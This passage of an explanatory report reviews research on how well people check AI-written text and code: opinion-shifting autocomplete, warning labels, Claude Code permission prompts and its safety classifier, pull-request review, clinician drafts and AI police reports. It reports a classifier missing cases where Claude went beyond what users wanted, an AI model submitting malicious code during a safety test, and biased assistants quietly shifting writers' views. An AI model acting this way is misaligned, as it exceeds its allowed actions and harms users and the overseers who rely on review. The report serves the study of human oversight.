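People normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. The suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had finished searching, and it was easier to judge a sentence than to compose one. The interviewees therefore spent much of their time deciding whether they agreed with things they hadn't thought of. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another admitted drifting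 from a neutral position but didn't mind because "I can always change it".

Interviewees then made the accepted sentences their own by shortening them, swapping in their usual words and adding examples from their lives, but they generally kept the original point. Two people who disliked a suggestion argued against it in their writing, so the suggestion still determined their subject.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which fits the idea that evaluating suggestions used up time they saved on typing. The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and still 1.65 times as high in the text that writers typed themselves.

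Some of that link could run the other way, since a model asked to continue a sentence about bullying will suggest more about bullying. But assistants were assigned at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those with none, so the suggestions must account for at least part of the difference. The numbers come from the same sessions as the original result, so they help explain it but don't independently confirm it.

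The interviewees felt in control throughout, and they were in the sense that they could reject any suggestion. But they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. If its interruptions kept them from thinking of an idea, and it never suggested that idea itself, the draft showed no trace of it. This omission is unusual because the missing idea would have been the writer's own.

People can feel in control of a text without feeling that it is theirs. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. People tended to feel ownership of work they had led or rewritten, and to disown work in which they had only approved the AI's suggestions. The survey was small and exploratory, but it suggests that someone can call a text faithful and send it under their own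 name without feeling fully responsible for it.

### Do warnings help?

The easiest remedy is to tell people what the AI does. Röttger and colleagues tried this with 669 new writers. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the notice listed changes that writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes they tend to welcome, or both. None of the notices significantly changed how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or how often they preferred it. Each notice went to only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change of several percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

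Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't the reason writers accept the distortions. Writers may know about them and accept them in exchange for clearer prose. They may also have been unable to act on the warning. A head of purchasing who hears that the AI gets prices wrong can check the quotations, but a writer who hears that the AI makes opinions seem more extreme has no way to tell which words to change in a paragraph they agree with.

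Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants in their second experiment that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished writing. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of participants who weren't told. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside the suggestions.

A study of chatbots gives some reason to doubt that warning people about AI influence would be enough to prevent it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some of them saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they came away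 about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

Warnings can work, though. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in their opinions by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear further difference. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, so its effect was the reverse of the banner's. People's stated trust in a system seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

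The difference may depend on whose side the AI appears to be on. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the participant's stated position, except when that position was near the middle of the scale, so most warned participants had a view to defend against an opponent. Ibrahim's chatbot agreed with the user, and Röttger's models expressed the writer's own opinion, so participants had nothing obvious to resist. The autocomplete experiment fits this explanation less well, because some of its participants must have disagreed with the suggestions. The explanation remains a guess, since no study has compared the same warning in a debate and in a writing tool. If it is right, warnings will help people who approve AI text least, because they are usually reading something written on their behalf.

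Labels for the eventual reader don't look promising either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a little-known policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, even though nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label. The label named the author without suggesting any bias, so it was a milder warning than Orchinik and Rand's, but it is close to what most proposed disclosure laws would require.

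### Where the slant came from

Röttger and colleagues measured distortions that nobody had asked for and that three ordinary models most likely acquired in training. In the autocomplete experiments, researchers chose the model's slant. The models in all of these studies had no known aims of their own.

The autocomplete experiments come closest to showing what a system with an agenda could do. The 2023 assistant's bias was blatant, with 86% of its complete suggestions supporting the assigned side, yet most people still thought it was balanced. But its effect on their opinions was modest, and many people have no firm view on the question it addressed. Neither experiment shows how far a biased assistant could change someone's opinion on a matter they know well, or whether slight changes in opinion would serve a misaligned system's aims.

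The writers also had little at stake. They were anonymous, they gave their opinions on subjects chosen for them, and nobody they knew would read the result. Someone signing a letter to an employer or a court would probably take more care, which might reduce the model's influence. In the 2023 experiment, the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned 0.38 further towards the model's side than unaided posts did, on a scale from −1 to 1. For people who took four to six minutes, the difference was 0.20. Jakesch and colleagues didn't assign the writing times, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as already having firmer views.

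## Software: permission prompts and code review

Unlike someone sending a letter, a programmer approving a command can usually see what it will do. If people approve harmful text only because its effects are hard to foresee, we would expect programmers to catch nearly every harmful command.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, a product of the AI developer Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt with the proposed command and waits for a yes or no.

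Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed.

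Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. A classifier, meaning an AI model that checks commands in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, testers blocked six, or 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. A company that required approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than with the classifier alone.

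Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and a low human score helped its case. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A programmer who could lose a week's work would presumably check more carefully. But even if programmers working on their own code were four times as likely as the testers to block the command, they would still approve it nearly half the time.

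Data from real use support the same conclusion, though more weakly. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users choose their own mode, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap.

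The classifier also does worse on some real cases than on the planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company said the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of constant confirmation prompts and that the classifier is better. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

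### Fatigue, habit and rarity

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of this drop. Another part may be that people who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they are overrepresented among those who reach 50.

However, fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 874 would still have approved it, compared with the 910 who did. Most testers were approving without much thought from the start of the session or soon after.

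People who approve permission prompts without reading them may have learned the habit from other computer warnings. Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure people's responses to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held people's attention better. A permission prompt looks much the same every time except for the command, which is the part people need to read.

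Separately, people are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists study this by asking people to search images for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, and varying how many of the images contain one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss rare targets, and researchers have found the problem hard to fix.

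*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 results from 29 publications to examine why people are more likely to miss rare targets. They might become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they might demand stronger evidence before reporting one. The combined results show a large change in the evidence people demand and no reliable change in their ability to tell the difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect is probably too high, but the direction was consistent.

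Demanding more evidence before raising an alarm can be sensible. Suppose an airport screener checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a knife. If she misses 7% of the knives and wrongly stops 7% of the harmless bags, she makes about 70 mistakes, nearly all of them needless searches. Now suppose she requires more evidence before stopping a bag, and misses 30% of the knives. If her ability hasn't changed, the standard mathematical model of detection implies that she will wrongly stop fewer than 1% of the harmless bags. She makes only about 11 mistakes, but three of them are missed knives, up from about one. The change would be an improvement if all mistakes were equally serious, but it is a terrible one at an airport, where a missed knife is far worse than a needless search.

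Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Programmers get similar feedback whenever they approve a command and their work continues normally.

Rarity alone doesn't explain why 86% of testers approved the dangerous command. People in search experiments know what they are looking for and have nothing else to do, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and nobody had told them to look for danger. In that respect they were more like the physicians who missed a misspelled drug name.

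### Why users reject more plans

Before starting work, Claude Code also shows users a plan. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

The two percentages can't show this by themselves, because a rejection rate depends on how many items deserve rejection as well as on how carefully people look. If a share b of items is bad, and users reject a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the rejection rate is

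b × h + (1 − b) × f

Users can reject the same share of plans overall but miss different shares of the bad ones. Suppose 45% of plans are bad, and users reject 80% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones. They reject about 39% of all plans and miss a fifth of the bad ones. If 75% of plans are bad, and users reject half of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones, they still reject about 39% overall but miss half of the bad ones. Similarly, a high approval rate doesn't prove that review is careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 3% were bad.

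The experiment showed that people can approve a bad command even when it is in front of them. Nobody has published a similar test with bad plans, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of plans are wrong.

People probably still read plans more carefully than permission prompts, because plans arrive less often, come at a natural pause in the work, and cover something the user cares about. But users can reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted, which takes no technical knowledge, so a rejection is poor evidence that they would notice a technical mistake.

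People also reject a lot of finished code from AI agents. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code through a pull request, which lets others review the changes before someone merges them into the project. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had rejected 4,274 of 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents in popular projects, or 39%. This matches the figure for plans, probably by coincidence, since projects close pull requests for many reasons. But people clearly do turn down AI work when they receive it as a substantial proposal.

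Some users let the classifier approve commands but choose to keep human approval for text that other people will read. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers who use the classifier for *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article for Anthropic. One engineer uses it for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, he checks the review before it goes out. A manager at another company set the classifier not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

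### Reading code that will run later

Even with the classifier, people still need to review code and decide whether the resulting program is any good. According to Anthropic, the classifier checks commands, but edits to files inside a project go ahead without its approval because people can review them later through version control, which records every change.

A command takes effect immediately, but a few lines of code in a payroll program may do nothing unusual until the last day of February. The reviewer has to work out from reading the code what it will do in situations that haven't happened yet.

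Flaws in AI-written code may be harder to catch in review because the code looks tidy. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared over 500,000 samples in two programming languages and found that the AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also found AI-written code compact and regular, and advises reviewers not to focus only on excessive complexity. Tangled code is a useful sign that a human programmer was struggling, but AI-written code may contain a serious flaw without looking tangled.

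Reviewers spend longer on code they think an AI wrote, but perhaps without scrutinizing it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, and the same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, and for one 25-line passage the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

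Participants' eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Longer jumps usually mean that a reader is skimming, so the label seems to have led participants to spend more time on the code but not to read it more closely, even though many said they had been more thorough. Jump length is an indirect measure, because it doesn't show how hard someone is thinking while looking at a line. Counting the faults participants found would have been more informative, but the researchers planted faults in the files only to make the task realistic and didn't score whether anyone caught them.

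Nobody seems to have published a miss rate for people reviewing AI-written code, as has been done for doctors and managers reviewing documents. Most of the evidence comes from records of whether reviewers commented and what they decided, which don't show what they overlooked.

### What the records show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only 15.9% had a comment from a human reviewer.

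These figures overstate the problem. Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review because they couldn't tell the two apart from the records. The collection also includes pull requests that were still open or had been rejected, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), so many of the unreviewed changes had not been merged.

A fairer test compares AI and human authors within the same projects, where people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human programmers'. By subtraction, the figure for agents in the remaining projects was about 10%. The amount of review a change gets therefore seems to depend much more on the project than on whether a person wrote it.

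About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Someone who tells an agent to try again has reacted to the code but may not have evaluated it.

Projects also seem to review some kinds of changes more than others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. For AI agents' pull requests, these projects skipped review for 69% of changes to tests, 41% of restructuring work and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human authors ranged from 8% to 14%. Reviewing the riskier changes first is sensible, although a badly written test can leave a later fault undetected. The share of projects that merged all of their agents' work unreviewed fell steadily over the period studied.

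In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual reviewers grow more lenient. They studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, made over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines dropped by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

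Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. That argument is weak, because reviewers have less to comment on when code improves, and a rational reviewer in the checking model described earlier spends less time when faults become rarer. All four main agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so the same figures could come from careless reviewers or from well-informed ones.

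### More code per reviewer

The best evidence on workload comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

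| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

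Nearly all of the drop in human review came from reviews with comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved the extra pull requests without it.

In the checking model, halving the best checking time raises the share of faults a reviewer misses from about 8% to 29%. Yet at the company, neither the share of changes later reversed nor quick follow-up fixes increased. The AI-written code may have had fewer faults, or automated review may have caught more of them. Reversals may also be a poor measure. He et al. warn that reversals don't capture defects that take longer to appear, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

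Studies disagree about how often AI-written code is modified later. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that changes involving AI needed more follow-up modification. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which programmers modified agents' code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of those modifications were corrections.

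Speed is just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than humans', perhaps because the agents had smaller and better-defined tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others by the same author and of similar size, and got slightly more comments. An AI-written change could therefore get as much attention as any other while the total volume of changes reduced the attention available for each.

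Human review has also thinned in open-source projects for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. About 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use still got a formal review from another person, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. Changes from accounts that used automation to submit in bulk got a human review less than 30% of the time.

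Anthropic has gone further than most companies in having AI write its code. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers still spent the same number of hours reading each other's code, a change that once got an hour of review would now get 80 seconds, or eight minutes if they read for six times as long. The amount of code is a crude measure of how much review is needed, since some of it may be tests or repetitive material that nobody needs to study. Even so, people can't be reading most of it as carefully as they could in 2024.

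Companies can respond by deciding which code a person doesn't need to read. Meta has automated the review of changes it considers low-risk, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the median review took 35% less time for these changes than for changes that people reviewed. AI can also assist human reviewers, though *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which experts given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

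### What tests catch and what readers catch

Programmers check code by reading it and by writing automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

Suppose the housing association from the first section has a program that works out when a tenancy ends. It takes the date of the tenant's notice and adds three months. A reviewer sees a line that adds three months, which is correct, and moves on. A test that tries 30 November may show that the program crashes, because there is no 30 February. Tests can try hundreds of dates in a second and run again after every change, without relying on a reviewer's attention. They also show how the new code behaves with the rest of the program, which a reviewer would otherwise have to imagine.

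Suppose an AI system writes both the program and its test on the mistaken assumption that the notice period is two months. The program adds two months and the test checks for two months, so the test passes. A housing officer who knows the contract would spot the mistake immediately. Tests are good at catching code that does something its author didn't intend, but if the author intended the wrong thing, catching the error usually takes a reader who knows what the program is for.

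Reviewers can also object to problems nobody thought to test for, such as a program that keeps tenants' bank details for no reason. But Khojah and colleagues cite research in which most changes resulting from code review improved structure or documentation, and only about 15% affected what the code did. They also cite an experiment in which reviewers who believed a machine had written the code looked less at the code and more at its tests. That is a reasonable way to save effort if the tests cover what matters.

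AI-written code that passes its tests is often insecure. Ordinary tests check whether a program does what its users want, but not whether it also lets a stranger read their data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a benchmark that ran working attacks against AI-written web applications. The attacks succeeded on around half of the programs that had passed their functional tests. In another benchmark, built from real projects, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. These rates apply to the models tested, and later models may do better.

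Human judgement doesn't reliably catch insecure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, use the term "fake fix" for a repair that passes the tests a programmer can see but leaves the security flaw in place. They plan to measure how often programmers submit fake fixes with and without AI help, using hidden tests that run only after submission. They expect programmers to submit more of them with AI. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, however, none of the 16 repairs made with AI were fake fixes, compared with two of the 16 made without it. The pilot is too small to support a conclusion either way.

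These flaws were presumably all accidents, but people have also put harmful code into shared projects on purpose. In July 2026, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The best-known human case is xz-utils, a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden a back door in it. Anyone could inspect the project's code, but Freund found the back door while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slow, not while reviewing the code.

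The project had very few reviewers, so its failure is weak evidence of how a well-staffed team would have done. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and had become a maintainer with the authority to publish new versions. Anyone who counted those contributions as clean audits would have grown more confident with each one.

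## Records and incidents: approved text in use

Much of what we know about approved AI text in everyday use comes from readers who happened to notice a fault after the text had gone out. Hospitals and police forces also have records of how staff use AI drafts. These records cover far more text than any experiment, but they rarely show whether the approved text was right.

### Clinicians ignore most drafts

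Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal. In some hospitals, clinicians now see an AI-written draft reply next to the patient's message and can start from it or write their own.

In an early five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians had a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4 available for 9,621 of their replies. The average clinician started from the draft 20% of the time, but those who answered the most messages tended to use the drafts less, so only about 14% of all these replies began with one. The clinicians spent as long on each reply as before, although they reported less mental strain and exhaustion.

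*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found seven studies of AI drafting tools in live use, all with GPT-4. Average use was no higher than 20%. In one study it was 17.5%, and clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If both percentages are shares of all drafts, clinicians made real changes to about six of every seven drafts they used. Use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that also included nurses. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concluded that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

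These clinicians look much more careful than the physicians in Biro's simulated inbox, who on average missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts and often sent them unedited.

### What the editing is for

Part of the explanation may be that clinicians edit drafts to suit themselves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American hospital system. The hospitals didn't use AI drafts, so the researchers couldn't observe real edits. They used nearly all of the conversations to train models and tested drafts of replies to a few hundred other messages. A program compared each draft sentence by sentence with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add and delete.

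By this measure, the best drafts would have saved clinicians 25% to 26% of the editing. The researchers also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated each clinician's reply as a draft for the other two, which would have saved 24%. A qualified colleague's reply needed about as much editing as the best AI drafts, so a heavily edited draft may have had nothing wrong with it.

But some of the differences matter to patients. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% and medication in 5%, and were far more likely to offer an assessment or a treatment plan straight away. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that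 the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

A clinician who read the draft only for errors could easily have approved it without noticing the missing question. Developers can reduce this fault, since instructing the models to consider each type of content raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 26%. But developers first have to know what is missing, and these researchers had 13 primary care staff to help them work out what a good reply contains.

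### How low use and high miss rates fit together

The physicians in Biro's study had to work from the draft, whereas clinicians in practice can ignore it. Ignoring a bad draft protects patients even if the clinician never notices what is wrong with it. But clinicians will probably ignore drafts that ramble or miss the point and edit those that read well. Hu and colleagues describe a small study of 42 messages in which clinicians' choices closely matched automated scores for qualities such as coherence and readability. A fluent draft could score well on these qualities even if it contained an out-of-date vaccine recommendation.

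The percentages also can't be compared directly, because usage is a share of all drafts, most of which are presumably fine, and a miss rate is a share of the faulty ones. In a simulated oncology study, also in the 2025 review, doctors judged that 7% of drafts could cause severe harm or death. Suppose an AI system drafts replies to 10,000 messages and the same share, 700 drafts, is dangerous. If clinicians start from 20% of drafts, without regard to which are dangerous, they will use 140 dangerous ones. If they then miss two-thirds of the dangers, as the physicians in Biro's study did, about 93 dangerous replies will reach patients. If they used every draft and missed the same share, about 467 would.

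Neither rate comes from a real inbox, and clinicians may well avoid dangerous drafts more than others, so 93 isn't an estimate for any hospital. But the example shows that the pilots and the simulation can both be right, and that low use can keep the number of bad replies down even when the clinicians who use drafts check them poorly. If better models lead clinicians to use 80% of drafts, more faults could get through unless the drafts also become safer.

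Nobody planted errors in the live pilots, so they can't be used to measure how often clinicians miss errors. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians did rewrite the substance of the drafts, though they kept the pleasantries. Clinicians in that pilot who had access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but the time they took per reply didn't change. They may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts, or they may have had more text to read.

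### What health workers say about checking

Hospital staff also draft documents with ordinary chatbots that their hospitals haven't set up for this, so nobody logs what text they use or edit. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of 126 respondents, 56 used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly discharge summaries and referral letters.

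These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record. Sixty-four percent had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record.

The other 36% may not have encountered an error, or may not have looked closely enough to find one. The survey asked only about errors that people had noticed, and couldn't count any that had reached a record. People also tend to overstate how carefully they work, and 60% of the invited staff aren't in the results. The 70% figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

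Users who trusted AI more checked a smaller share of its output, but the link was modest (a rank correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people check less, as the checking model predicts. Or people who check more may find more errors and lose trust. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two.

Stoiacovici and colleagues also cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers rated the AI-written and physician-written versions about equally good overall, but the AI versions contained more errors, mostly omissions. Checking each line of such a summary for accuracy wouldn't reveal a missing diagnosis.

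### Police reports and the vanishing draft

When a hospital's system saves both the AI's draft and the final reply, researchers can measure the difference. Users of Draft One, the best-known tool for AI-written police reports, often can't make this comparison. Its maker, Axon, also makes body cameras. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera but doesn't use the video. A version of ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a narrative of the incident.

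The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, studied user manuals and public records in 2025 and described how officers approve text generated by Draft One. The draft contains bracketed placeholders that prompt the officer to add details, but the officer can delete them instead. The officer corrects the text, then signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made the necessary edits. They copy the text into their report, and the draft disappears when they close the window.

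Axon keeps no copy of the original draft that its AI tool, Draft One, writes. One of its product managers said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. Some departments can't list the reports that began as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 from about four months because it requires each one to include a line saying that Draft One was used.

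Comparing Draft One's draft with the final report is the obvious way to find out how many of the AI's mistakes officers correct. Without the draft, an investigator who finds a false sentence can't tell whether the AI wrote it and the officer missed it, or the officer added it. Axon's representatives compare not saving these drafts to using a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report they typed themselves. That is a fair point about an officer's own drafts, but it doesn't apply to text the AI wrote. EFF also reports a bug that let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts at least three times.

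An officer's signature on an AI-drafted report is weak evidence that the officer read it carefully. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about "an otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. The prosecutors blamed AI. They warned that an officer who vouched for such a report in court would be proven wrong, and they decided not to accept narratives written with AI help. The same article describes a university exercise in which experienced officers correcting prewritten reports missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife.

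Reports also need a supervisor's approval, and supervisors send many back. The 92 reviewers in the blinded study described earlier approved only about 22%, which Adams and his colleagues say matches estimates of how often real supervisors approve a report on the first attempt. But a supervisor who wasn't at the scene is unlikely to know who was, so they could reject most reports and still approve that one.

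### Where the saved time went

Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that users of Draft One spent 82% less time writing reports. To test the claim, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. They measured the time between opening a report and submitting it. Across 755 reports, the tool made no significant difference to that time. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

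Reports in Manchester had taken about 55 minutes on average, and the researchers planned a trial big enough to detect a saving of ten minutes. It could have missed a smaller saving, but was very unlikely to miss one of 82%.

The Manchester result is compatible with careful review, since officers may have used the time they saved on writing to check and correct the draft. This seems to have happened in Anchorage, Alaska, where the police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, the deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had used up some of the time saved. But the Manchester trial measured only total time, so it can't show how long officers spent reading the draft or whether the finished reports were better.

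If careful review takes up most of the time that AI drafting saves, an organisation can't review carefully and still keep the full saving. The hospital pilots that measured reply times found no saving either. A police force that reported an 80% saving would have good reason to check how closely its officers were reading the drafts.

A different tool had worse results in Britain, where it turned interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements for Hertfordshire police. The ACLU cites an evaluation that found the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the AI's statements were harder to read than officers' own, and that some contained invented details. The evaluation covered the tool's first version, so later ones may do better.

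### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

A clinician or police officer who approves a bad draft may never hear about it, but someone who sends an AI-written message to a partner or parent usually finds out quickly how the recipient reacted, and sometimes goes back to the chatbot to complain.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw summaries.

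The researchers studied what they call action distortion, which happens when a person's actions stop matching their values. For example, a busy resident might have an AI draft a public comment on a building project, and the comment might not reflect what the resident thinks. Nobody can see a person's values in a chat transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They rated the potential as severe if the user handed over many decisions and actions in different areas of life. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages or plans, and users then seemed to follow them word for word.

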